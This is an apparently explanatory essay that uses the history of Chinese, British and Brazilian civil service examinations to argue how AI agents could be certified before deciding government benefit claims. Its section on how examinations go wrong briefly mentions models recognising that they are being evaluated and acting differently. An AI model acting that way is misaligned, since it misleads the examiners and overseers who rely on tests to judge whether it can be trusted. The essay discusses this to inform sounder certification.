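# What civil service examinations teach about certifying AI for government authority

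## What an entry examination certifies, and what it would certify in an AI

An entry examination is a test that a person must pass, or rank high in, to be appointed to state office. Chinese dynasties chose officials this way from about the seventh century until 1905. Britain adopted examinations for its Indian administration in the 1850s, the United States adopted them for part of its federal workforce in 1883, and independent India still runs them on a very large scale. According to Greenway's *Test of the best* (2023), their original purpose was to put able people in office in place of well-connected ones.

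American states already use AI to process unemployment claims and permits, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). Suppose a benefits office is about to let an AI agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself) grant or refuse claims. What should the agent have to pass first? An official who refuses a claim exercises public authority, the legal power to make decisions that bind people, and has usually had to satisfy an examiner before getting that power. The counterpart for an AI agent would be certification, a formal finding that a candidate, human or AI, meets the standard for a stated task.

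New York City did not test its MyCity chatbot enough on local rules before launching it to guide business owners through them, and the chatbot wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, as *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) recounts. A similar error by an agent with public authority, rather than one that only gives advice as MyCity did, could stop somebody's income.

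### How a pass turns into an office

A government or an examining commission decides who may apply and what the syllabus covers. Examiners write the questions, candidates answer them under supervision, and markers grade the answers. Stricter systems use blind marking, in which markers don't know whose work they are grading. An appointing authority then uses the results to fill posts. Many systems add probation, a trial period after the examination in which the state can still refuse or end the appointment. Most also keep some exempt posts, which an agency can fill without the examination.

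Modern professional licensing has much the same structure. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) describes bodies that write their own tests and others that accept tests from a shared agency. It notes that even a government agency acting as a neutral party between candidates and the public has to ask members of the profession what a beginner should know. This dependence can create a conflict of interest, because the people who understand a job best may also gain from deciding who gets it. Medieval guilds, for example, set entry rules more to control their trades than to guarantee competence. Certifying AI agents raises a similar problem, since many of the people who know a model best work for the company that sells it.

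Passing an entry examination confers no power by itself. The power comes from the appointment and the statute behind the office. Margolis and colleagues compare the credential to a driving licence, which a delivery driver needs but which doesn't come with a job. Certification of an AI agent would likewise be a finding about the agent, and a legislature would still have to decide whether software may hold the power in question. German law already separates the two by allowing a fully automated decision under its general administrative procedure act only where a specific legal provision permits one, as Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain in *Germany* (2026).

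### What a score predicts

Predictive validity is how closely test scores track later job performance. Researchers usually give it as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports averages over many studies: 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, 0.33 for samples of the work itself, 0.31 for tests of general mental ability (0.23 in a later update) and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. These figures cover many kinds of jobs and are not estimates for any historical examination.

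These correlations are also lower than the figures psychologists used to quote. A standard summary from 1998 put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. When employers hire people based on a test, those hired have similar scores, which shrinks the correlation, and earlier researchers had corrected for this. But about 80 percent of the studies tested existing employees, who had seldom been hired based on the test in question. The shrinkage in such studies is usually small, so the large correction inflated the result.

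What is a correlation of this size worth? Zeidner and Johnson (1989), in *The Utility of Selection for Military and Civilian Jobs*, set out a formula that goes back to the psychologist Hubert Brogden:

mean job performance of those hired = validity correlation × mean test score of those hired

Both means are measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the average applicant. The formula assumes that expected performance rises in a straight line with the score. If scores also follow the bell curve and the employer hires from the top down, the mean score of those hired equals the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the share of applicants hired. For the top 10 percent, that is 0.1755 divided by 0.10, or 1.755. Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix*, a table for animal breeders, who use the same calculation to select parent stock, gives the same value. At a correlation of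 0.2, recruits are expected to perform 1.755 × 0.2 = 0.35 standard deviations above the average applicant, and at 0.5, 0.88 above. A worker 0.35 standard deviations above the average outperforms about 64 applicants in 100, and a worker 0.88 above outperforms about 81.

| Share of applicants hired | Mean test score of those hired | Expected performance, correlation 0.2 | Expected performance, correlation 0.5 |
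|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 2.665 | 0.53 | 1.33 |
| Top 10% | 1.755 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Top 50% | 0.798 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Psychologists once thought such correlations nearly useless. By an older index, a test with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the error in predicting one person's performance by only 13 percent. Taylor and Russell (1939) objected that such a test is far more useful than that to an employer choosing among many applicants. Their argument uses the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait a test screens for, which here is the ability to do the job satisfactorily. If the base rate is 50 percent and the employer hires the top-scoring tenth on a test with a correlation of only 0.2, 64 percent of the recruits will be satisfactory.

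That is a real gain, but 36 of every hundred recruits are still unsatisfactory. A state that appoints hundreds of clerks can tolerate this, because the good appointments outweigh the bad and supervisors can deal with the bad ones individually. An office that gives all its claims to one AI agent has made only one appointment, so it has no others to offset a bad one.

### Ranking candidates and certifying them

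The calculation above concerns ranking. *Criterion-Referenced Scoring Compares Performance to a Standard* (Houck, 2022) distinguishes scoring that compares test-takers with one another from scoring that compares each with a fixed standard. Ranking suits an employer with more applicants than posts, while certifying suits an authority that wants to know whether a given candidate is good enough, regardless of how many others are. Certifying requires a passing score, which NCME's *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025) defines as the lowest score at which an examinee counts as competent or receives the credential.

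An AI agent needs the second kind of test. Someone always comes first in a ranking, even when all the candidates are poor. A state may have to accept that when it recruits people, since someone must do the work. It doesn't have to appoint software, because the officials who handle claims now can continue if every agent on offer is inadequate. Claimants are owed a lawful decision, even if a rival product would have made more mistakes. The last row of the table shows that when an office has one candidate and takes it, selection adds nothing, however valid the test. Ranking can still help an office decide which products to examine closely.

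Margolis and colleagues point out, however, that scores on credentialing examinations are meant to show that a candidate has reached minimum competence, not to predict success on the job or distinguish between qualified applicants. A pass mark for a benefits agent therefore means little until someone has shown that agents at that mark keep their errors on real claims within a stated limit. Setting the mark also takes judgement, because a high mark turns away some sound agents and a low one lets in some unsound ones. A benefits authority has good reason to worry more about letting in unsound agents, since turning away sound ones mostly causes delay and expense.

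In American professional testing, a "licence" is usually compulsory and a "certification" is usually voluntary. Certification of an AI agent for public authority would be compulsory, so it would be closer to a licence. Some credentials also lapse unless the holder takes further training or another test, and this rule could clearly apply to software that its maker keeps changing.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

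Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things, such as personality, that nobody can check directly. Greenway describes a 1953 British exam for Colonial Office applicants that allowed 90 minutes for three short essays. One question concerned the aims of taxation, and another whether legislation on horror comics could make people good. The exam plainly measured quick, fluent writing, but it may not have measured the ability to govern. Even if high scorers went on to have better careers, that would not settle the question, because superiors might promote people who write like them.

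AI testing has the same difficulty. Developers score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report the results as if a score were the same as a capability. The gap between the two is wide for government work. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used the literature on public administration to draw up criteria that require a benchmark to use realistic public-sector tasks, link them into whole processes, and report cost and fairness as well as accuracy. They screened 1,304 papers on benchmarks for agents and found no benchmark that met all the criteria.

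Past failures support testing whole processes. Scholars who studied the Dutch benefits scandal and MIDAS, Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, often blamed too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it. Giving an agent a complete file and testing only its verdict would repeat that mistake. Real claims arrive with documents missing, and a refusal has to reach the claimant in a form they can contest.

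Sackett and colleagues found that tests built around a particular job tend to predict people's performance better than tests of general traits. For the same reason, it would be natural to examine an AI benefits agent on benefit claims, but this is an inference from human evidence, and only data on AI agents at work can confirm it.

### Three degrees of authority

The standard should also depend on what the agent may do after it passes. Rystrøm and colleagues describe agentic systems in their typology as ones that pursue complex goals, act with autonomy and affect their surroundings. A benefits agent might ask for a payslip, query a tax register, work out an entitlement and send the letter. An examiner therefore has to judge the agent's sequence of actions as well as its answer.

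At the lowest degree of authority, the agent advises an official, who makes the decision. German law places few restrictions on such systems, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may stop exercising their own discretion and accept whatever the system recommends, a tendency known as automation bias. The European Court of Justice took a similar view when it held that a score from Schufa, a German credit-scoring company, is itself an automated decision if a bank's refusal of credit depends heavily on it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies Canada's safeguards even to a system that only summarises a client's information for the officer who determines eligibility. The Canadian approach seems sounder for a certifier, because advice is safe only if the official would catch the errors. An examiner could test this by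 giving officials files with wrong recommendations and counting how many they correct.

An agent with the next degree of authority issues decisions itself, under fixed rules. The Canadian guide exempts a system that merely applies a limit set by regulation, such as a programme's minimum age of 18. Germany's general act limits full automation to cases with neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation" (latitude in judging whether a legal condition applies). Few decisions have qualified so far, including broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registrations. The code for social benefits is looser and allows full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case.

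An agent at this level must recognise the claim that does not fit the rule, which is harder than applying the rule to the claims that do. Rules can also mislead when they look complete. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses benefits to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which might in practice exclude women who had taken maternity leave.

Deciding with discretion is the highest degree. Here the law leaves a choice, such as whether hardship justifies waiving a repayment, and two competent officials may lawfully disagree. Because there is no answer key, an examiner would have to assess the agent's reasons, its consistency between similar cases and its respect for the limits of the power. Lower degrees can also involve discretion. Rystrøm and colleagues note in their study of benchmarks that an agent that only compiles evidence is already choosing what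 to include and how to present it.

### How examinations go wrong

Four problems recur in the history of examining people for office. Cheating produces scores that don't reflect the candidate's own ability, as when someone steals the exam paper or sits the exam in another's name. Rote preparation is legal and often admired, but once candidates have drilled the expected answers, their scores reflect the drilling. Patronage is appointment at the discretion of a powerful person, usually to reward kin, friends or supporters. It can survive the introduction of an examination through posts exempt from it, or through examiner capture, in which those who gain from the result control or influence the examiners. A loyalty test is any question or inquiry meant to establish a candidate's political allegiance, and it can deprive the state of able people whose opinions have no bearing on the work.

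All four can occur with AI agents in some form. A vendor may help write the test for its own product, and a government can demand political conformity of a model as it can of a clerk. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, has much the same effect as a leaked exam paper, though it can happen by accident. Test recognition, in which a model detects that it is being evaluated and may act differently as a result, has a less exact parallel. Human candidates always know when they are sitting an examination and can behave accordingly, which is one reason states added probation.

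## Song China: marking papers without knowing the candidate

The Song dynasty took power in China in 960 and made written examinations the main route into government. De Weerdt (2022), in *The Chinese Civil Examinations*, attributes this to the early emperors' wish to curb regional military commanders and powerful families. The plan would fail if those families controlled the results, and they had opportunities to do so because examiners knew the candidates. Under the Tang dynasty (618–907), candidates had sent examiners samples of their writing before the test, which the examiners took into account. Local officials also had discretion over whom to recommend.

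Earlier emperors had tried to correct favouritism after the examinations. In the ninth century, Tang emperors struck relatives of high officials from the lists of successful candidates or ordered them to sit again. In 985 the second Song emperor, Taizong, revoked the degrees of several sons and cousins of senior officials because people would suspect favouritism even if the men had passed on talent. As long as examiners knew whose work they were reading, nobody could tell a deserved pass from a favour, and an able candidate could lose his degree because of a powerful father. Blind marking would protect such candidates as well as those without connections.

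### Closing the channels of favour

A Song candidate first sat an examination in his prefecture. If he passed, he took the departmental examination in the capital and then the palace examination, which the emperor supervised. The safeguards reached the capital first and the prefectures decades later.

| Year | Measure |
|---|---|
| 992 | Officials cover candidates' names at the palace examination, and the chief examiner goes into seclusion |
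| 1007 | Name covering reaches the departmental examination |
| 1015 | Clerks begin recopying papers in the capital |
| 1032 | Name covering reaches the prefectural examinations |
| 1037 | Clerks recopy prefectural papers, and examiners may no longer serve in their home prefectures |

According to Asia for Educators' *Song Dynasty China*, a Columbia University teaching resource, the emperors did not much mind if the examinations missed some talented people, as long as those who passed made good officials. The candidates cared far more about fairness, and the government adopted anonymous marking to increase their confidence in the examiners.

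Officials replaced each name with a number, so an examiner could no longer look for a friend's son by name. Empress Wu's government had already hidden names in 702. The method had an obvious weakness, because a teacher or family friend might still recognize a candidate's handwriting. Officials took eight years to fix this at the departmental examination.

Clerks recopied every paper so that examiners couldn't recognise a candidate's handwriting. The work must have been enormous, since De Weerdt puts the number of prefectural candidates at about 20,000 in the early eleventh century and 400,000 by the middle of the thirteenth. The clerks had to keep the candidate's wording, though, so an examiner could still spot a phrase that he and the candidate had agreed on beforehand. Recopying also hid some useful evidence, because examiners who saw only copies couldn't tell from the handwriting that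 one person had written two papers.

Isolating the examiners made secret agreements harder. When Su Yijian became an examiner in 992, he went straight to the examination compound so that nobody could petition him on the way, and later examiners did the same. The court also forbade examiners and high officials to contact each other before an examination. These rules did not address examiners' existing loyalties or favouritism at the top of government. Under the later Ming dynasty, candidates from the home areas of the grand secretaries, the emperor's senior ministers, were more likely to place in the higher tiers of the palace examination, according to *Favoritism in Meritocracy*.

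Local officials' discretion to recommend candidates was probably the most valuable channel of all, because most candidates failed in the prefectures. Zhou Yuwen (2012), in *宋代科舉報考人數與錄取人數失衡問題因應對策之分析*, a study of the imbalance between candidates and places, explains that the court had once let each prefecture pass a proportion of its candidates, but then switched to fixed numbers. As more men entered, a smaller share passed, and the prefectural examination became the main bottleneck. In 1090 Fuzhou had 40 places for 3,000 candidates. An official who could choose freely among them had a great deal of patronage to hand out, which he lost when his discretion ended.

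Blind marking did not affect the routes into office that bypassed the examinations. A senior official could still pass on a claim to a post, and some people bought titles. De Weerdt notes that, as competition grew, these routes came to supply more titles and offices than the examinations did. People with the *jinshi*, the highest degree, held about 38 percent of posts in 1046 but only 21 percent in 1213. Blind marking also did not help people who could not afford books and years of study, and most scholars came from landowning families. About 57 percent of the graduates on lists from 1148 and 1256 had no father, grandfather or great-grandfather in office, although most had some relative in the bureaucracy.

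Other abuses did not depend on recognising a candidate. *论宋宁宗朝科举制度之演变* (Zhuge Yibing, 2022), a study of the examinations under Emperor Ningzong (1194–1224), finds that cheating became rampant. Candidates registered in prefectures where they did not belong, smuggled in books and hired ghostwriters. The chief minister Han Tuozhou also used the examinations against followers of the Learning of the Way, a Confucian movement that his faction opposed. Covering their names did not protect them, because an essay could reveal its writer's doctrine. *The Thorny Gates of Learning in Sung China*, a social history of the examinations, titles its chapter on this later period "The failure of fairness".

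### What changed in the prefectures

The best evidence that the safeguards changed who passed comes from *Elite Capture, Meritocracy and Social Stability* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). It uses data on prefectures from 960 to 1127 to study the reforms that made papers anonymous and ended local officials' discretion to recommend candidates. The reforms should have made more difference in prefectures with prominent elite families than in those without, because favouritism was more likely where such families lived.

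The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which in its simplest form is one subtraction:

estimated effect = change in prefectures with prominent elite families − change in prefectures without them

Suppose, with invented numbers, that commoners' share of passes rose from 30 to 45 percent in the first group and from 40 to 45 percent in the second. The estimated effect would be 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general spread of schooling.

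Chen and colleagues found that the reforms raised the share of successful candidates from commoner backgrounds. Commoners who passed also came closer to their elite counterparts in scholarship and political achievement. Prefectures with prominent families had less social unrest after the reforms than the comparison would otherwise predict.

The finding on later achievement is the most informative of these. Examiners could have raised the commoners' share by lowering the standard for them, but the new recruits would then probably have done worse in later life. The finding also doesn't fit the idea that only the most brilliant commoners had passed before, because admitting more would then have lowered their average. It looks as if the old system had chosen too few commoners, and the wrong ones. Political achievement is an imperfect measure of ability, though, since careers also depended on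 connections. For example, *Meritocracy and the Networks It Forged* (Bai and Jia, 2026) finds that in the later Qing dynasty, ties to powerful examiners helped strong performers reach high office.

The fall in unrest is plausible, because ambitious men with no hope of office could be dangerous. Hong Xiuquan, who founded a rebel kingdom in 1851, had repeatedly failed the examinations. Zhou argues that the Song court tolerated huge numbers of candidates to keep them on its side, and eliminated them in stages to soften the disappointment. Governments should not expect this benefit from testing software, because it comes from examining people.

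In testing for cause, the design deals well with changes that were the same everywhere, but the large growth in the number of degrees may not have been one of them. Wang Ruilai (2025), in *科举的宋代转折及其历史意义*, a study of the examinations' turning point under the Song, traces that growth to Taizong's accession in 976. Elite families had a limited number of sons, so the extra degrees may have gone mostly to commoners. If so, the shift toward commoners could have been largest where elite families had previously taken most of the passes, and the subtraction would not remove it. The two groups of prefectures also competed in the same examinations in the capital, so a reform that changed results in one group could have affected the other.

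The reform introduced anonymity and ended recommendation together, which makes it hard to know whether either would work alone. Anonymity may have produced most of the reform's effect, or it might have been nearly useless if local officials could still decide who went forward. The difference matters for AI because a government could hide vendors' names from its graders and still let a minister choose which products they test.

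### Blind tests in Brazil

Brazil's hiring reform makes it possible to study the parts separately. The 1988 Constitution required public employers to hire impartially. Federal employers complied at once and began marking written tests blind, because a test that showed the candidate's name would have broken the new rules. State governments took much longer to comply. *Designing Gender Equity* (Mocanu, 2023) uses more than 35 million official documents to compare federal and state recruitment for the same occupations before and after the change. The study concerns bias against women, whereas the Song reforms targeted family influence, but both involve blind marking.

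Women's final scores rose by 0.07 standard deviations and men's fell by about as much, which reduced the gap by 0.14. The gap narrowed in the written tests and showed no statistically significant change in the interviews and oral examinations, where evaluators could still see the candidate. Evaluators therefore don't seem to have compensated for anonymous marking by grading women more harshly in person. Women's chance of getting the job rose by 0.3 percentage points and men's fell by 0.4, which cut the gap in hiring rates by about 44 percent. Women also became more likely to apply.

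Employers complied in different ways, depending on the occupation, and Mocanu compared the results:

| Selection before the reform | Change | Effect on the gap in hiring rates |
|---|---|---|
| Written tests only | Marked them blind | Fell by 0.5 percentage points, from 1.5 |
| Interviews and oral tests only | Replaced them with a blind written test | Fell by 7 points, from almost 17 |
| Interviews and oral tests only | Kept them and added a blind written test | Fell by 5.9 points, from almost 17 |
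| Both kinds | Marked the written test blind | No improvement on average |
| Both kinds | Marked the written test blind and dropped the interview | No improvement |

The bottom two rows show that blind marking is not a complete remedy. Where an interview also counted, blinding the written test helped women only if that test carried enough weight in the final score. Dropping the interview did not help women. Mocanu's explanation is that the interviews, though biased, gave employers useful information, and losing it cancelled out the gain from removing the bias.

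Mocanu also looked at stages that employers can't easily blind. In more recent recruitment, women scored the same as men on CVs and blind tests but about 4 percentage points lower in the other stages. This penalty shrank when more women sat on the committee, because the men on it then marked female candidates more generously. Female evaluators were harsher on female candidates than their male colleagues were.

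These results measure fairness between groups, not how well recruits later did their jobs, so they can't settle what happened in China. They do make it doubtful that the Song court achieved much between 992 and 1032, when it covered candidates' names in the capital but not yet in the prefectures. They also suggest that the court lost something by ending recommendation, because a local official may have known things about a candidate's character that no essay would show.

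### Hiding whose system it is

This case supports the rule that people who grade an AI system should not know whose it is. The lesson carries over from people to machines more directly than most because it concerns bias in the grader, and AI agents can also have human graders. Even without corruption, an official who has used one company's products for years may trust them too readily, or may know that a minister has already praised the supplier.

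Removing the vendor's name from a model's output corresponds to covering the candidate's name, and graders could probably still identify the source. A model's answers can have a recognisable length and layout, recurring phrases, and a standard apology before a refusal. A grader who uses the product every day could learn to recognise these patterns, much as a Song examiner recognised a friend's handwriting. If the grader is an AI model, it might respond differently to output that resembles its own. An examining body could therefore do what the Song clerks did and put every agent's findings into one standard form before anyone marks them.

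Hiding which AI system produced the answers should not involve rewriting them. The Song clerks changed the handwriting but kept the words, because the examiners had to judge the words. In a benefits office, the wording of a refusal letter is part of the agent's work, since the claimant has to understand it. One set of graders could judge the decisions in a standard form, and another could judge the letters as written, accepting that some of the agent's style will be recognizable. Neither arrangement makes the graders independent of the vendor, which requires separate rules about who employs and pays them.

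Anonymous marking also requires more than one candidate. Song examiners had many papers to mark, but when an office is considering a single AI agent, replacing its name with a number hides nothing. The examining body could mix that agent's decisions with decisions on the same claims by other agents and by human officials, and reveal who made each decision only after the marks are final.

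## Ming and Qing China: set essays, official doctrine and examiners' protégés

The Ming dynasty (1368–1644) and the Qing dynasty (1644–1911) kept anonymous marking below the palace examination, but they had far more papers to mark. In *Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion, 1400–1900*, Elman (2014) estimates that about 1.5 million men sat the local examinations every two years around 1500. Setting essays with fixed parts, on a short list of books, made marking on this scale feasible and also let candidates know exactly what to practise.

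### Three examinations and long odds

*Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia, 2015), a draft study of the system's abolition, describes the examination ladder under the Qing.

| Examination | How often | Title gained | What the title brought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefectural | Twice every three years | Literatus (*xiucai*) | Exemption from taxes and corporal punishment, and a chance to teach or manage local affairs |
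| Provincial | Every three years | Recommended man (*juren*) | Eligibility for lower office |
| National, with a final ranking in the palace | Every three years | Presented scholar (*jinshi*) | In many cases, high office |

At least two million men registered for each prefectural examination in the mid-Qing, and quotas allowed about 30,000 of them to pass, or 1.5 percent. Elman's count of local candidates in 1850 is higher, at 4.5 million. A man could try as often as he liked. If every attempt carried the same chance, his probability of passing at least once in ten attempts was:

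1 − (1 − 0.015)¹⁰ = 0.14

Even a very persistent candidate would probably never reach the lowest degree. At the highest level, 112 national examinations produced about 27,000 presented scholars, or around 240 each. Literati were about 24 years old on average, and presented scholars about 35. Some men never stopped trying, and Elman writes that emperors worried when the number of candidates over 80 rose sharply.

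Preparation took money as well as years. Bai and Jia cite an estimate that a family of five needed about 1.5 acres of land to support one candidate for the first examination, and that only 30 to 40 percent of late Qing households owned more than that. Clans sometimes pooled money for a promising boy from a poor family.

A candidate's chances also depended on where he lived. The World of Chinese's *Three Famous Chinese Imperial Examination Cheats* recounts that critics accused the examiners of regional discrimination after the examination of 1397. Southerners were richer and did better, so in 1425 Ming officials set a ratio of 60 southerners to 40 northerners among the highest graduates. The Qing court gave each prefecture a quota that hardly changed between 1724 and 1905, regardless of changes in its population. A pass therefore showed that a man had done better than other candidates from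 his prefecture, and the competition was harder in some prefectures than in others.

### How the eight-legged essay worked

From about the 1470s the best-known examination paper was the eight-legged essay, a commentary on a short passage from the Confucian classics. Its "legs" were sections written in parallel, in which each sentence was paired with another that had matching grammar and a related thought. The opening sections and the conclusion were in fairly free prose, and the number of legs varied from six to as many as twenty (Kirkpatrick and Xu 2012, *The Ba Gu Wen（八股文）*). The candidate had to write as if he were the sage who had spoken the passage.

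Wang Ao, a Ming master of the form, wrote an essay that candidates studied for generations. His topic was a line from the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his disciples: when the people have enough, how can their ruler have too little? Elman's translation in *Classical Reasoning in Late Imperial Chinese Civil Examination Essays* (2022) divides the essay as follows.

| Part | Its task | What Wang Ao wrote |
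|---|---|---|
| Breaking open the topic | Introduce the theme in two sentences | When the people prosper, so does the ruler |
| Receiving the topic | Carry the theme forward | The people hold the ruler's wealth, so he cannot be poor alone |
| Beginning discussion | Go deeper, often with the background to the passage | Confucius's disciple You Ruo was advising a duke who had raised taxes because he lacked money |
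| Initial leg | Open the argument in parallel sentences | If the ruler takes only a tenth, households will have savings and fields will have grain |
| Transition | Lead into the main argument | How, then, can the ruler alone be poor? |
| Middle leg | Develop the argument in parallel | The ruler can draw on what households and fields contain, so he has no need to hoard |
| Later leg | Extend the argument in parallel | There will be enough for rituals and tribute, and enough for guests and war |
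| Conclusion | Close in free prose | The tithe was meant to benefit the people, so why raise taxes? |

In the middle leg, Wang says the ruler could have everything if it stayed in village households, "with no need to hoard it in his treasury". In the matching sentence, he says the ruler could use everything if it stayed in the fields, "with no need to accumulate it in his vaults". Households match fields, and the treasury matches the vaults. A reader who knew the form could see at once whether a pair of sentences balanced.

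### Easier to compare, easier to rehearse

When every candidate wrote on the same passage in the same order, an examiner could compare one opening with another. Elman notes that the fixed form helped examiners grade more efficiently, as did the poetry question the Qing court restored in 1756. Other officials could also easily check for breaches of form. When officials reviewed provincial papers from 1855, they found that candidates had made more additions and corrections than the rules allowed and that copyists had left out words. Academia Sinica's *Communication from Ministry of Personnel on the Administered Punishments of Officials* records that examiners lost between three and twelve months' salary and that successful candidates had to miss the next national examination.

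Checking whether an examiner had judged an argument well was much harder. According to Elman, examiners eventually had too many essays to read each one carefully, and the final rankings were "very haphazard". A common format makes fair comparison possible, but examiners still have to read the essays carefully.

De Weerdt describes a market in real and mock examination questions and in collections of successful and unsuccessful essays, many of them compiled by former candidates. Topics came from a small set of books, so candidates could guess which passages were likely to come up and rehearse essays on them. This was not cheating, but an examiner reading a polished essay could not easily tell whether the candidate had composed it that day or adapted one he had memorised.

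Candidates also used illegal methods. Zheng's *How students cheated in exams to get into China's imperial civil service* describes a copy of the classics little larger than a matchbox, with characters the size of a grain of rice, which a candidate could sew into his clothes or the sole of a shoe. He still had to write the essay, unless he hired a substitute. In 1825 Li Yinquan, who already held the provincial degree, agreed to sit the Shaanxi examination for another man, for 1,800 taels of silver if he passed and 200 if he failed. According to Academia Sinica's *Communication from Ministry of Rites on the Unsuccessful Imposture*, the fraud failed and was punished with a flogging of one hundred strokes.

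The examination also displaced the schooling that should have come before it. Every county had state schools, but Elman says they did little teaching and became places where students waited for the next test. He compares this to letting Americans enter medical school by passing an entrance test without first attending college. Families paid for the real teaching, and they had every reason to choose teaching that prepared students for what the examiners would reward.

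### Did the form reward rote learning?

Chinese reformers of the early twentieth century thought the essay had ruined the country's educated class. According to De Weerdt, they said it favoured memory over argument and sound over content, and filled candidates' heads with useless knowledge. Kirkpatrick and Xu quote a later critic who says that "talent selection became talent obliteration". Much earlier, the Qianlong emperor (reigned 1736–1796) complained that he couldn't understand many of the essays.

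De Weerdt thinks this picture is badly wrong, relying largely on Des Forges's (2021) close reading of the essays and their critics. Good writers varied the number of legs and deliberately broke off parallels, and examiners noticed. Critics also expected a candidate to show "[his] own intentions" after speaking for a sage. Des Forges adds that anonymous marking made originality more valuable, which makes sense because a candidate had only his writing to distinguish him from thousands of others.

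Two essays support the defence. Wang Ao wrote in the voice of a disciple of Confucius telling a ruler that raising taxes would not make him richer, which was a pointed thing to say in a government examination. Tang Shunzhi, who came first in 1529, wrote about Zi Mo, a thinker who tried to avoid two extreme doctrines by standing halfway between them. Despite the rigid form, Tang argued well that holding to the midpoint whatever the circumstances is itself a third extreme.

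However, these famous essays show what the form allowed, not how tired examiners judged thousands of ordinary ones. Fang Bao, who edited an official collection in the eighteenth century, admired Wang Ao's plainness and complained that later writers had been ingenious without matching him. Both sides are probably right about different candidates. Those near the bottom of the pass list may have got there by avoiding mistakes, while those near the top needed some originality.

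Neither side's case settles whether the examination measured the ability to govern (its construct validity). Des Forges shows that the essay could measure literary judgement, and perhaps the ability to develop a thought under constraint. Both are useful in an official, but neither shows whether he could audit a granary or repair a dyke. The dynasties may have tolerated this partly because clerks, who were barred from the examinations, worked in every county and prefectural office. *Designing Heaven's Will* (2021) explains that new officials were also evaluated after three years of service, and could then be promoted, transferred or demoted. An AI agent that decides claims by itself has no clerk to support it, so a test of general ability would leave more unexamined for the agent than it did for a magistrate.

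### An approved reading of the classics

Both the form and the content of the essay served the dynasty. Candidates had to follow the interpretations of Cheng Yi and Zhu Xi, Song philosophers of the Learning of the Way. Song officials had suppressed this movement, but the Mongol Yuan dynasty adopted its readings for the examinations in 1313, and the Ming and Qing made them the official standard. The examination could thus come to require a doctrine the government had once excluded, yet continue much as before.

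Candidates had limited room for criticism in the set essays. They had often ended their essays with a rhetorical flourish, but in 1543 a dispute broke out over veiled criticism of the throne in the conclusion of a Shandong essay. Elman reports that such flourishes then became less common.

The emperor set the ranking in the palace examination, the final stage, where clerks didn't recopy the papers, as Wang (2025) explains in *Whispers from the hall of secrets*. A graduate could therefore regard his rank as a gift from the ruler. According to *Favoritism in Meritocracy*, this stage favoured Ming candidates from the senior ministers' home areas, who were also more likely to win places in the Hanlin Academy, which led to the most promising careers.

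Huang and Yang, in *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism*, argue that the examination system protected the throne. A Chinese official owed his position to an examination and could always be replaced by another graduate, whereas a European nobleman had land and a title that his king had not given him and could use them to resist. Among 12,752 Ming candidates, they found that family background had no significant effect on performance at the first two levels, but wealthier candidates did worse at the highest level. They suggest that the court may have deliberately held back men with independent means.

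The measure of wealth is the number of a candidate's wives, which might also reflect his age, so the last finding is suggestive at best. The first finding is hard to reconcile with research on the Qing that De Weerdt cites, in which men with higher-ranking ancestors were more likely to pass and a father's rank strongly affected his son's appointment, though the studies cover different dynasties and use different methods. Still, the broader argument requires only that there were enough qualified men to make any official replaceable, not that poor men had an equal chance.

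VoxChina's *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China* argues that from the Song onwards emperors gained power over the elite while the state lost power over society, as local families took over much of local governance. If so, judging the examinations by how long emperors stayed on the throne would miss much of the harm they did, because a ruler can be secure while his government becomes less capable.

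Peng argues in *The Myth of Meritocracy* that the examinations produced officials who had internalised the state's values. Part of the evidence is a count of words in the classics, where characters such as "virtue" and "heaven" appear far more often than administrative terms. The count shows what candidates studied but not whether they believed it, because a sceptic with a good memory could write the same essay as a believer. Elman finds that dissenting views multiplied under the Ming and that private academies often became centres of political opposition.

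Zhu Xi had seen this difficulty as a local official in the 1150s, when he set students a question that asked how they had put their reading of the *Analects* into practice. He warned that those who hadn't were studying only out of self-interest. His question was better than most, but students could prepare an answer to it too. Somebody has to watch an official in office to learn whether he acts on a doctrine. Political tests of AI models have the same problem, because a model that gives the approved answer may not act on it later.

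### The examiner as patron

Anonymous marking does not prevent a relationship between examiner and candidate from forming once the result is known. A successful candidate had a tie to the examiner who passed him, and a tie to a powerful examiner could help him for the rest of his career.

Bai and Jia's 2026 study of Qing careers, *Meritocracy and the Networks It Forged*, followed 24,269 people from 112 national examinations to see who became a top official. Strong performance and a tie to a powerful examiner each raised a man's chances, and each helped more if he also had the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tie raised a weak performer's chance of high office from 1 to 2 percent and a strong performer's from 4 to 12 percent. The tie would then add 1 percentage point for the first man and 8 for the second.

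This pattern made patronage hard to see. Because examiners mostly helped men with excellent results, each promotion looked like a reward for merit, and it was easy to overlook the strong performers whom nobody helped. Bai and Jia think this helps explain why people continue to accept such systems even when connections matter greatly. The ties remained valuable after the political upheavals of the 1840s, although different examiners had the influence.

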